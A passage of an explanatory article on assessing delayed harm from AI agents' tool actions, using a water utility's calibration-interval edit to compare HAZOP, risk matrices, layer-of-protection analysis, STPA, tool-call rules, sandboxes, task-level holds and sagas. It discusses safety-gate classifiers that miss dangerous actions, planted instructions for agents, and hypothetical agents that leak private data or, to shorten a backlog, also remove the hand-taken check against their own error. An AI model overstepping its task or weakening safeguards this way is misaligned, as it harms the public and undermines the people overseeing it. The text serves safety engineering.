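The harder objection is that software tools change much faster than pipes. A developer can add an option to a tool that makes the previous day's HAZOP worksheet wrong. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026), a literature review, identifies the same problem in chemical plants, where conventional studies are periodic and centred on documents, which limits how well they track changing risks.

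Plants deal with this partly by reviewing changes. The IEC standard calls for regular reviews of existing studies, and its current edition adds that a study of a proposed change should consider the whole system, not just the part being changed. Under that rule, the calibration edit would be a reason for a review because it alters how staff maintain an instrument that controls treatment.

The IChemE Safety Centre describes a shorter exercise called Delta HAZOP. It drops the guide words and looks for creeping changes since the last full study, using incident reports, records of past changes and data such as how often a safety system has activated. Repeating the full study tends to produce few important new findings after two or three rounds. But Delta HAZOP needs at least one good full study of the plant in operation and a team that knows the unit very well, and a utility that has just given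 its agent a set of tools lacks both.

A utility could automate some of this with a program that compares each tool's description and permissions with the version the team studied, and blocks the tool or sends it for review if they differ. This would catch the new option on Tuesday, but it would miss an engineer connecting a second controller to the analyser, because nothing about the tool has changed. To catch that, staff would have to check which agent tools can affect the instrument as part of the utility's ordinary procedure for changing the plant. Chambers warns that even reassessment triggered by events can miss some risks that vary over time.

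### Using a language model to write the worksheet

Having a language model do the study would save the most labour. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tried this on a portable system for producing drinking water. They gave the model examples and led it through the analysis in several prompts. People who knew the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Fulford and colleagues present the model as support for the early stages of finding hazards, but advise caution in some parts of the work.

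In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models do the analysis without people. They gave each model the same engineering drawing and prompt, then compared its worksheet with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' version. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet.

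However, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most, averaging 34.3 per worksheet, so even at 37% only about 13 of them would have been valid. A worksheet can evidently look a lot like an expert's and still be mostly wrong, probably because HAZOP worksheets use a small, repetitive vocabulary.

The suggested safeguards were also heavily biased towards procedures. This is a problem for agent tools, because a procedure such as "remind staff to check the interval" is much weaker than a limit built into the tool.

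The models, which included GPT-4o, are old by now, and current ones would probably write far more valid scenarios. They still could not account for a controller that is missing from the drawing. A model could reasonably draft the rows before the meeting, and the technician and the operator could then strike out the wrong ones and add what is missing. They might check only the rows already on the page, but the team could reduce that risk by discussing each node briefly before looking at the draft.

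### Ranking the rows, and the trouble with risk matrices

A worksheet with a hundred rows needs an order of priority. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Each cell has a colour or rating, and the team places each worksheet row in a cell.

The risk analyst Tony Cox described serious faults in this method in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Its bands are wide, so very different risks can share a cell, while two similar risks on either side of a boundary get different ratings.

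Suppose one likelihood band runs from 1% to 10% a year, the next begins at 10%, and the middle severity band runs from £100,000 to £1 million. One kind of wrong edit has a 9% chance a year of losing £900,000, for an expected annual loss of £81,000. Another has an 11% chance a year of losing £110,000, for an expected annual loss of £12,100. Both are in the middle severity band, but the second is in a higher likelihood band, so the matrix ranks it above the first, even though the first has an expected loss more than six times as large.

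Cox also showed that when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. An agent's edits probably follow this pattern, with many small clerical errors and the occasional one that affects the water.

Multiplying scores does not solve the problem, because a less severe failure can still rank above a more severe one. In a related method, failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, Chambers scored four possible failures of the factory vehicle from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three scores. An attack on the sensors that hides a real obstacle had the highest severity, 10, but its product was 160. A planning failure that leads to erratic movements and longer routes had a severity of 7 and a product of 168. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 10 is not necessarily ten times as bad as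 a severity of 1.

The 2016 edition of the HAZOP standard dropped a passage that mentioned ranking deviations with risk matrices. Primatech commented that the deletion would make no difference in practice, since teams rank whole accident scenarios instead of deviations. A matrix can still quickly separate trivial rows from ones that need more work. For the calibration edit, though, the likelihood band would depend on whether the other checks work, which is what the team needs to examine.

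### Process safety time

Process safety time is the period between a failure in a process or its controls and the accident that follows if nothing intervenes. A safeguard is useful only if it detects the problem and finishes its response within that time.

Process safety time is similar to the recovery window, but it starts when something in the plant first goes wrong rather than when the agent acts. In the example, the agent makes the edit on day 0, and the plant first departs from its design on day 30, when nobody calibrates the analyser. The water becomes unsafe from about day 63, so the recovery window is about 63 days and the process safety time is about 33.

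Each safeguard has its own deadline. A weekly sample may come up to seven days after the drift has grown large enough to detect, and a technician may need three more days to arrive. The technician is sure to arrive in time only if the drift is detectable by day 53. It probably will be if the drift is gradual, but it might not be if the analyser stays accurate for seven weeks and then drifts quickly.

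A low-chlorine alarm on a separate analyser, by contrast, sounds only when the chlorine falls below a limit, perhaps a few hours before unsafe water leaves the plant. Staff then can't wait three days for a technician, so they have to dose by hand or shut the works down. At the Alligin treatment works, almost seven hours passed between the dosing failure and the first call to an operator. Even when the recovery window is nine weeks, the last safeguard may have only hours to work.

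### Counting the protection layers

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which chemical companies developed in the 1990s, estimates how often an accident will happen despite the safeguards. Teams often use it on the worst scenarios from a HAZOP. It takes one cause and one consequence at a time, and needs two kinds of number: how often the cause occurs, and how often each protection layer fails when the plant needs it. The basic formula is

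accidents per year = causes per year × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

The team compares the result with a target. If it is above the target, the plant needs another layer, a more reliable layer, or a change that makes the cause less frequent.

The plant figures that follow are made up for illustration. Suppose the agent makes 0.5 dangerous interval edits a year, or one every two years. A low-chlorine alarm and the weekly hand-taken sample each fail to stop the accident one time in ten. The utility's target is at most 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years.

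0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 accidents per year

This is one accident in 200 years, which is 50 times the target rate. The utility then adds a gate, a second model that judges each edit before it runs. If the gate misses 17% of dangerous edits, as Anthropic's classifier did in a small test on coding actions, the rate falls to 0.00085 accidents a year, which is still 8.5 times the target.

The calculation so far gives the alarm credit as a protection layer. In the original example, though, the alarm reads the same analyser that has drifted, so it cannot sound. Its failure probability in this scenario is therefore 1, and it gets no credit.

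| Layers that earn credit | Accidents per year | Multiple of the target | Miss rate the gate would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and weekly sample, no gate | 0.005 | 50 | – |
| Gate, alarm and weekly sample | 0.00085 | 8.5 | 2% |
| Gate and weekly sample | 0.0085 | 85 | 0.2% |
| Gate only | 0.085 | 850 | 0.02% |

If a gate is good enough alongside two working safeguards, it has to be a hundred times better without them. Nobody can tell which situation the utility is in by judging the agent's action alone. The calculation can also help the utility decide where to spend money. Moving the alarm to a separate analyser cuts the risk to a tenth, as does cutting a model's miss rate from 17% to 1.7%, and moving the alarm may well be cheaper.

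The maximum interval from the worksheet would work even better. Suppose that rule failed one time in a hundred, perhaps because an instrument was missing from the list. Together with the weekly sample and an independent alarm, it would bring the figure to 0.00005, half the target, without a second model.

### Where the numbers are weak

Several of these inputs are hard to know. The gate might miss nearly every edit that looks like clerical work. The one-in-ten figure for the weekly sample has to be the chance that the whole routine fails to find the drift in time, not the chance that a single sample misses it. Staff who skip one sample because they are short-staffed are likely to skip the next.

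The frequency of the cause is also uncertain, and an agent can raise it by working faster. If a human planner makes 200 interval changes a year and an agent makes 2,000 with the same error rate, the agent makes ten times as many dangerous edits, and every result in the table is ten times as high. Rating each action separately does not show this effect, because each edit is no more dangerous than before. The agent's errors may also come in batches. An agent that wrongly concludes that 90 days is a safe interval will probably apply it to every analyser on the list in one session.

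The formula's largest assumption is that the layers fail independently. At Alligin, six of seven relevant safeguards did not work effectively. If seven independent safeguards each failed one time in ten, the chance of at least six failing would be about six in a million. Regulators investigate sites where safeguards have failed, so one case is weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, shared weaknesses, such as poor maintenance, are a much more plausible explanation for the failures at Alligin than bad luck.

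The analysis by Chambers shows how much a risk estimate depends on whether the protection layers are independent. One scenario starts with a navigation error, once every ten years, that could make the factory vehicle hit something. Four layers bring the estimate down to one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target. But according to the worksheet, the first layer, software that detects anomalies, might fail along with the navigation model if both learned from similar data. Without that layer, the estimate only just meets the target. Two of the other layers, a remote override and an emergency stop button, need an operator to react. If the same person is responsible for both and the analyst counts them as one layer, the estimate becomes ten times worse than the target. Chambers concludes that for AI systems, "independence of protection layers cannot be assumed".

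The same doubt applies to a gate that has only the agent's information. It should get little credit for this scenario, even if its miss rate on other actions is low.

The weekly sample may not be independent of the agent either. At many utilities it would be a recurring job in the same maintenance software. An agent trying to shorten a backlog could extend the calibration interval and make the sample quarterly in the same session. The same mistake would then create the hazard and remove the plant's last working safeguard against it, so 0.1 would be the wrong number to put in the formula.

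## Examining how control goes wrong with STPA

HAZOP looks for deviations, and layer-of-protection analysis multiplies together the probabilities that each safeguard will fail. In the water utility example, however, the software and the dosing controller work as intended, the technicians do their jobs, and the analyser drifts no more than normal.

STPA is a method for finding this kind of accident in advance. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, based it on a theory that treats accidents as a loss of control over a process, whether or not any part has failed. A controller, which can be a person or a program, gives commands to a process and gets feedback from it. It chooses commands using a process model, which is its current picture of the state of the process. If that picture is wrong, a controller that is working correctly can still give a dangerous command.

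### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson's main example in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Staff were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. The safety equipment worked as designed. An automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor burst.

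The operators had turned up the heat because the restart seemed slow. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and they thought the alarms and pressure swings were normal. Tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Like the calibration edit, this change did no harm until much later.

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a milder case on Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferries came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove the cars.

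Leveson argues that the older methods miss such accidents because software rarely breaks. More often, it does what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous. HAZOP compares behaviour with a design intent, so it helps little when the intent itself is the problem. A HAZOP team can catch the calibration edit as a deviation from the 30-day interval, but not once somebody has approved 90 days as the new standard.

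### The dispute with HAZOP

Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in all evaluations so far, STPA had found every accident scenario that HAZOP and other older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They supported this only by pointing to workshops at MIT. In slides from MIT (2024), Leveson wrote that HAZOP "doesn't work for software or complex systems". *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* is more careful, calling HAZOP very powerful and acknowledging that the very few scientific comparisons often used simple systems or inexperienced STPA teams.

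The comparison that Leveson rates highest is a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant by Jamal and colleagues, who seem to include Thomas. Before the plant's carbon dioxide removal system went into operation, an expert HAZOP team studied it and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team had missed the need to cut off a gas supply when another unit shut down, and this omission contributed to the fire. An STPA team identified the need using only the earlier design information, without knowing about the fire. It had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time.

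This is good evidence that STPA can find something an expert HAZOP missed, but much weaker evidence that STPA misses less overall, because it covers only one system, where the HAZOP had already missed an accident. A fair test would also include plants where something went wrong despite an earlier STPA.

*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023), from the Finnish research centre VTT, gives a more even-handed comparison. One team applied STPA and another applied HAZOP to the same system, and they found mostly similar scenarios in a similar amount of time. Heikkilä and colleagues thought STPA was better at finding hazards in a system that works as designed, and at checking whether a command had taken effect. But STPA required a much deeper understanding of the method. The teams had only two or three people each, and the conclusions rest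 on their own impressions.

In HAZOP's defense, Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOP studies, makes a good case that companies miss accidents mainly because they examine only normal operation. It says 70% to 80% of major accidents happen in other phases, such as startup, shutdown and maintenance, but more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited leave these phases out. *Business Case for PHA of Procedures*, a presentation for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, estimates that such studies miss perhaps 70% of the accident scenarios in non-routine operation.

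At several sites, the consultancy also had two equally expert HAZOP teams study the same unit. Each team missed only 5% of the major scenarios the other found. This shows that HAZOP is fairly consistent, but two teams using the same method could both miss the same scenarios.

Leveson's example partly supports this reply, since the plant at Moerdijk exploded during a restart. Calibration is also a maintenance task, so a HAZOP of procedures could cover it, and Primatech adds that a HAZOP node can also be a control loop. But neither a study of the restart at Moerdijk nor STPA would have helped unless somebody had doubted the old catalyst tests.

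In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, Ladkin (2014), who taught at Bielefeld University, agreed that traditional methods such as fault trees miss hazards, but preferred to add better checks to them. He also noted that Daniel Jackson of MIT had reworked one of Leveson's examples with Alloy, a language for modelling software designs, and found things that STPA had not. One of Ladkin's colleagues then found still more with a third method. Re-examining a known example may well reveal something new whatever the method, so no single comparison should carry too much weight. For the calibration edit, the choice of method probably matters less than whether the team studies maintenance at all and knows about the dosing controller.

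### Losses, hazards and control loops

STPA has four steps. In the first, the team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that, in the worst environmental conditions, will lead to a loss. For the utility, one loss is customers falling ill, and the hazard is the treatment works supplying water with too little chlorine. A drifting analyser is a possible cause of the hazard, not a hazard itself, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others.

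The team then restates the hazard as a constraint, in this case that the works must not supply water with too little chlorine. If that constraint is violated, another requires staff to detect the problem and stop the water from reaching customers.

The worst-case assumption replaces an estimate of likelihood. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, so they treat any release of radioactive material as a hazard even if the wind might blow it away from the nearest town. Similarly, the utility treats under-chlorinated water as a hazard without working out whether it will contain dangerous bacteria that day. Analysts therefore don't have to estimate some of the chain of uncertain probabilities that makes late harm hard to rate.

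In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For the calibration edit, the diagram has four loops.

| Controller | Command | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Set the calibration interval | Scheduling software | Confirmation that the record is saved |
| Scheduling software | Issue or cancel a calibration job | Technicians' work | Report that the job is done |
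| Technician | Calibrate | Analyser | The error found before adjusting it |
| Dosing controller | Raise or lower the dose | Chlorine in the water | The analyser's reading |

The first three loops form a chain from the agent down to the analyser. The analyser is also the sensor for the fourth loop, so a change at the top of the chain can affect the water without the agent sending the dosing controller a command.

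When the team works back from the hazard, it puts the chlorine in the water on the diagram first, so it soon has to add whatever controls the chlorine. If it started from the agent's tools, it could easily leave out the dosing controller, as can happen in HAZOP.

### The feedback that never reaches the agent

Leveson and Thomas use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. For example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to tell when the aircraft is skidding. We can use the same reasoning to find what feedback the agent is missing.

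| Responsibility | What the agent must know | Feedback needed | Does the agent get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the backlog | How many jobs are overdue | Backlog report | Yes |
| Keep the analyser accurate enough | How fast it drifts | Errors found at past calibrations | No |
| Avoid weakening a control on treatment | What relies on the reading | List of dependent equipment | No |
| Correct an interval that proves too long | Whether the reading is still right | Comparison with hand-taken samples | No |

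The agent's only feedback, the number of overdue jobs, is misleading. It falls when a technician does a job, but also when the agent postpones one, so the agent's edit immediately appears to have worked.

The edit also removes feedback from the rest of the system. A technician who calibrates the analyser on day 30 finds out how far it has drifted. Cancelling that job lets the error grow and puts off the measurement that would reveal it.

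Sending more data to the agent would solve only part of this. Its session will probably have ended by day 30, and a later session may have no record of the edit. The utility has to assign the last responsibility in the table to someone who will still be there, such as the process engineer, and send that person the calibration results and sample comparisons.

### Unsafe control actions and loss scenarios

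In the third step, the analyst looks for contexts in which each command would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways: it isn't given when it is needed; it is given when it shouldn't be; it is given too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it is stopped too soon or applied too long. The handbook reserves the last for commands that continue over time, which fits an interval that stays in force until somebody changes it.

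| Kind | Example for the agent |
|---|---|
| Not given | Calibrations keep finding large errors, and the agent does not shorten the interval |
| Given | The agent sets 90 days for an analyser that controls dosing and can drift too far in that time |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent lengthens the interval before anyone has reviewed past drift |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A longer interval meant to clear the backlog stays in force after the backlog has gone |

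The context is essential because designers would not include a command that was always unsafe. An automatic brake command is necessary on landing but dangerous during a normal take-off. Likewise, setting 90 days is unsafe only for some instruments.

In the fourth step, the team writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen or why a safe one might not work. In one scenario, the agent mistakes the calibration for routine servicing because the record does not mention dosing. The remedy is to add a field to the record that lists whatever relies on the instrument. In another, the agent treats postponing a job as completing it. A backlog report that counted postponed calibrations separately would make this less likely.

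In a third scenario, the agent makes no mistake. The interval stays at 30 days and the scheduling software issues the job, but a technician who is short of time closes it without calibrating anything. The software could refuse to close a calibration job until the technician enters the measured error, though a technician could still invent a number.

The HAZOP worksheet led to some of the same remedies, including a maximum interval and a notice to the engineer, so STPA's main addition here is attention to feedback. Leveson also recommends monitoring the assumptions behind a design, since most accidents follow a change that makes one of them false. At Moerdijk, a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have provided this monitoring. The utility could record, next to the new interval, the assumption that the analyser stays within tolerance for 90 days, and have the engineer check it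 against the weekly samples. The engineer could then catch the drift without anyone having predicted it on day 0, as long as the checks continued.

STPA does not produce a criticality rating that a permission system could use directly. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that neither STPA nor HAZOP gives guidance on which hazards to tackle first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking findings by the losses they lead to, and the MIT slides suggest considering how easily people can control or mitigate the problem instead of how likely it is. Ranking by loss would put the dosing analysers near the top of the utility's list, but it would give a change from 30 days to 31 the same priority as a change from 30 to 90.

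### From hazards to rules for an agent's tools

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it on frontier AI systems, and Doshi and colleagues (January 2026) adapt it to a single agent and its tools.

The example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. It can list events, change an event and send an email. A user who has a work meeting at noon books an appointment for the same time to treat a sexually transmitted disease. With the user's permission, the agent moves the meeting to three o'clock. It then emails the colleagues invited to the meeting and discloses details of the appointment. There is no attacker, and all three tools work correctly.

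To anticipate such cases, Doshi et al. first list the people affected, including those who never use the agent, such as the colleagues. They then write down what each group values and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information, and the colleagues value timely news, so another is a late notice. After identifying behaviour that could cause these losses, they require that emails leave out private information unless the user has authorised it, and that the agent promptly tell everyone attending about any change.

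The next step is to make the requirements precise enough for software to enforce. The first becomes a rule about where data may go. Event details are private to the attendees, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. The second becomes a rule about order, requiring one email to each attendee directly after every change. Software outside the agent would check each tool call against four kinds of rules. The right-hand column adds invented equivalents for the water utility.

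| Kind of rule | Calendar agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private data must not go into an email | No interval above the limit for an instrument that controls treatment |
| Must | Each change leads to one email per person attending | Each new interval leads to a notice to the process engineer |
| Allow | The first email to each person after a change needs no approval | Shortening an interval needs no approval |
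| Confirm | The user decides whether an email may include private information | The engineer decides when nobody has recorded what relies on the instrument |

The "must" rules are the least familiar. A permission system that only approves or blocks proposed calls cannot detect when the agent fails to make a required call, and this failure is the first of the four kinds of unsafe control action.

The rules depend on labels, but the Model Context Protocol's hints are optional and include little information about data. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose requiring every server to label what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. The software could then block private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world. A label of "unsure" would trigger a request for confirmation. For the calibration edit, it would be more useful to label the instrument's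 record rather than the tool, because the same tool makes both harmless and dangerous changes to intervals.

### What the Alloy check proves

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a small model written in Alloy. The model describes the tools, the messages between them and the labels, and defines a leak as private data reaching a tool that should not have it. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed limit. It quickly found a leak when the model lacked the rules, and found none once they were added. The agent could still create an event, move it and email everyone under the rules.

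This is stronger evidence than a batch of successful test runs, because the search covers every sequence within the limit, including ones that nobody thought of. It can also reveal a gap in the rules before anyone builds the software. But the result holds only for the model. A longer sequence could still contain a leak, and applying the result to real tools depends on the labels being right and the tools behaving like the modelled ones. The search also cannot reveal a loss that nobody wrote down. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls or measured how often it would interrupt users.

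The limit on length is a particular problem for late harm. Suppose the utility modelled the calibration edit with one step per day and searched up to 30 steps. The analyser would find no unsafe water, because the water becomes unsafe around day 63. A ten-step search with one-week steps would reach the harm, but the modeller would have to suspect a delay that long. The model would also have to include the scheduling software, the drift and the dosing controller, none of which appears among the agent's tool calls.

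Doshi and colleagues restrict their approach to agents with a narrow task, because precise requirements are hard to write for an agent that can do anything. They add that in some high-stakes settings an agent should have very little autonomy or not be used at all.

### Language models that carry out STPA

Listing every command, context and scenario is tedious, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) is an early example. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues went further and had their tool analyse its own design.

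In their tool, a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a slot for each combination of a command and one of the four kinds of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The utility's four loops, with one command each, would give 16 slots. The software also adds a slot for a constraint on each unsafe action, and it flags vague words such as "adequate" and standards it cannot verify.

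The slots stop a model from skipping a category, but the results still depend heavily on the model. Five models analysed a car's emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. No safety engineers checked the lists, so nobody knows how many entries were valid or what was missing. A longer list isn't necessarily better, since most of the scenarios were invalid when language models wrote HAZOP worksheets in an earlier test.

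For the self-analysis, Tetteh and colleagues treated the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer as controllers. They used the hazards to derive eight principles for running such a tool, including that it should log every call to the model. They had also written 21 principles for the analysis itself, such as not inventing standards. They then ran the tool on a description of itself and searched the output for words matching each principle.

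| Models | Principles for the analysis | Principles for running the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

The models had all 29 principles in their instructions, which makes this result less impressive, but they were not just repeating them. Under the same instructions, the eight principles almost never appeared in analyses of the braking system, while all eight appeared when the stronger pair analysed a separate tool for reviewing code.

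An earlier run had suggested that the tool covered all eight only when it had the full set of principles. Tetteh and colleagues reported that this result did not replicate under fixed settings. In the repeat, the weaker pair covered six of the eight with no principles in its instructions and three with the full set. Further repeats showed that much of the variation was noise.

The 21 principles helped most clearly in a test with 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations or missing categories. Adding them raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The score measures how well the written answers met the researchers' own criteria, so it does not show that a system designed with the tool would have fewer accidents.

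The tool also depends on the description it receives. When Tetteh and colleagues shortened their own tool's description by leaving out the part that compares several models' answers, the analysis no longer produced the principle about comparing them. A description of the utility that left out the dosing controller would cause the same problem as an incomplete HAZOP drawing.

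## Limiting and delaying actions instead of rating them

The approaches so far all depend on somebody knowing about the dosing controller, and supporters of limits assume that often nobody will. They argue that if nobody can estimate late harm well, developers should focus on keeping every action small, slow or recoverable, so that a wrong estimate does less damage.

A utility could limit its agent to changing one calibration interval a week, and it wouldn't need to know how chlorine dosing works to set that limit. But nearly all of the agent's actions are harmless, and the limit would slow those down too.

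### Sandboxes and narrow tool sets

The blogger Simon Willison was unconvinced by auto mode when Anthropic launched it in March 2026. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) preferred a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files a program can open and which network connections it can make, because it applies the same restrictions every time, while a model's judgement can vary. Auto mode's default rules also let an agent install any package the project already listed. An attack through the LiteLLM package on the morning of the launch had shown how a listed package can turn malicious if the project doesn't fix its version.

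Willison was mainly worried about attackers who plant instructions for an agent to read. His argument applies only partly to honest mistakes. A sandbox can stop an agent from reaching systems it doesn't need, but the water utility's agent needs write access to the maintenance software to do its job, and that access also lets it make the calibration edit.

Giving an agent fewer tools can help limit its actions. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. One system, APEXA, analyses diffraction data with 60 tools. A simple keyword program passes each request to one of five specialist agents, each with only the tools for its own work. The agent that moves motors cannot call the tools that overwrite files or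 start long-running workflows, regardless of its instructions.

Du and colleagues recommend treating an agent that controls instruments as a fallible operator. Where possible, the equipment's own software should limit how far and how fast a motor can move, so that a command outside those limits fails before it reaches the hardware. A gateway between the agent's computer and the control system can make every channel read-only except the few that a task needs to change. Because the gateway is separate from the agent, changing the agent's code cannot lift the restriction. The advice is sensible, but they give no figures on how many accidents such limits have prevented.

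The utility could replace its general tool for editing records with one that only postpones a job by up to a week. The agent then couldn't set the calibration interval to 90 days, but it could postpone the same calibration nine times with much the same result. The limit would therefore have to cover the total delay as well as each postponement.

### What each limit assumes

The table sets out the common kinds of limit, and what each would do about the change from 30 days to 90.

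| Limit | How it works | What it assumes | Effect on the calibration edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool set | The agent has only the tools its task needs | Somebody can tell in advance which tools those are | Stops the edit if no tool can lengthen an interval |
| Dry run | Software tries the action on a copy and reports what changed | The copy includes whatever acts on the change | Shows the two cancelled jobs only if the copy includes the scheduling software |
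| Staged release | The change applies to a few cases first, then to more | The early cases resemble the others, and harm appears before the next stage | Confines the drift to a few analysers |
| Spending limit | Software caps the total cost of the agent's actions | Harm grows with the money spent | None, because the edit costs nothing |
| Rate limit | Software caps the number of actions in a period | Harm appears before the agent has done much more | Reduces the number of analysers that drift at once |
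| Hold | The action waits before it takes effect | Somebody learns something during the wait | None unless somebody investigates |
| Saved prior state | Software keeps the old value | Somebody notices in time, and the old value is enough to put things right | Brings back the 30 days but does not correct the analyser |

Most of these limits work best when harm is quick. For a rate limit, the number of actions that an agent takes before anyone sees harm from the first is

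actions at risk = actions per week × weeks until the harm appears

If an agent changes 20 maintenance intervals a week and the harm takes nine weeks to appear, it makes 180 changes before the first one causes trouble. If it is limited to one change a week, it makes nine. A limit of a few commands per second may be strict enough for a motor that hits something immediately, but it would be useless for a maintenance schedule.

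### Holding back a whole task

A hold can cover a whole task instead of a single call. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a computer outage. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a staff channel. Each step is reasonable, but together they can leak the key.

Cordon makes the agent's changes to local files in a temporary copy and puts messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also records which results each action used. When the task is finished, Cordon checks everything together against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the organisation's policy. If the task passes, Cordon makes the file changes permanent and releases the approved messages. Otherwise it discards the changes and sends nothing.

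Chen, Dong and colleagues tested this on 45 workflows that would break a policy. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of them before any harm, and Cordon stopped all 45. Tasks also took about a quarter less time with Cordon than with ordinary execution, not counting time spent waiting for approval. These results don't show that Cordon would stop the calibration edit, because each workflow broke a policy that Cordon could check and the calibration edit doesn't break any.

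Checking the task as a whole could still help the utility. If the agent lengthens the calibration interval and also cuts back the hand-taken samples, a reviewer is more likely to notice the danger by seeing both edits together in the outbox than by seeing them separately. But Cordon releases the outbox when the task ends, perhaps an hour after the agent started, and the harm comes nine weeks later.

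### Sagas and compensating steps

Once an action has left the outbox, the only option left is to compensate for it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) addressed this problem for databases in *Sagas*. A transaction is a group of database operations that either all take effect or all fail, and a long one could lock records for so long that shorter ones had to wait. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes, so others can use its results before the saga ends. The database system guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating transactions amend the completed part.

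If T₁, T₂ and so on are the steps and C₁, C₂ and so on are their compensations, a saga that fails at step 4 runs as

T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄ fails, C₃, C₂, C₁

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. Colombo and Pace's *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* uses an online bookshop as an example. The shop takes a book out of stock, packs it, charges the customer and books a courier. If no courier is available, the shop refunds the customer, unpacks the book, puts it back in stock and sends an email to explain. Unlike a database rollback, this leaves traces, such as two entries on the customer's bank statement.

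*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied the method to groups of agents. In its example, agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel, a train to Cologne, another hotel and a flight home. If the flight home falls through, the system cancels the other bookings under each company's rules, and the agents plan again. A graph records which bookings depend on which, so the system can cancel only what the failure affects. The system also keeps a log outside the models, because a model may lose early details during a long task.

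The tests, from March 2025, were planning puzzles. In one, a flight delay disrupted the plans for a family dinner, and Claude 3.7 produced a new schedule that left the oven unattended, which the instructions had forbidden. This supports keeping the constraints in a separate log, but the tests did not involve cancelling real bookings. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a prompted language model to find the inputs for each compensating call, since the model may make them up.

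Compensation can also fail for ordinary reasons. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation is a separate operation, with its own permissions and ways to fail. For example, an agent may have had permission to place an order but not to cancel it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any policy allowing an action should also specify the compensation for that action and authorise it in advance. For the utility, compensating for a longer interval would mean restoring the old one and ordering a calibration at once.

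Sagas are a poor fit for late harm, even with a well-chosen compensation. A saga normally starts compensating when a step fails, and in the water example every step succeeds. Also, as Colombo and Pace explain, the system usually discards the compensations once the series has finished. The agent finishes the backlog on day 0, so by day 63 it has no compensations left to run. Some designs keep the compensations after the series ends, which would suit the utility better, but somebody would still have to notice the drift and trigger them.

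### Why restoring a checkpoint is not enough

Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that a user can return to after a mistake. A checkpoint covers the agent's conversation and perhaps its local files, but restoring it does not undo what the agent did at the bank, with the supplier or in the maintenance software.

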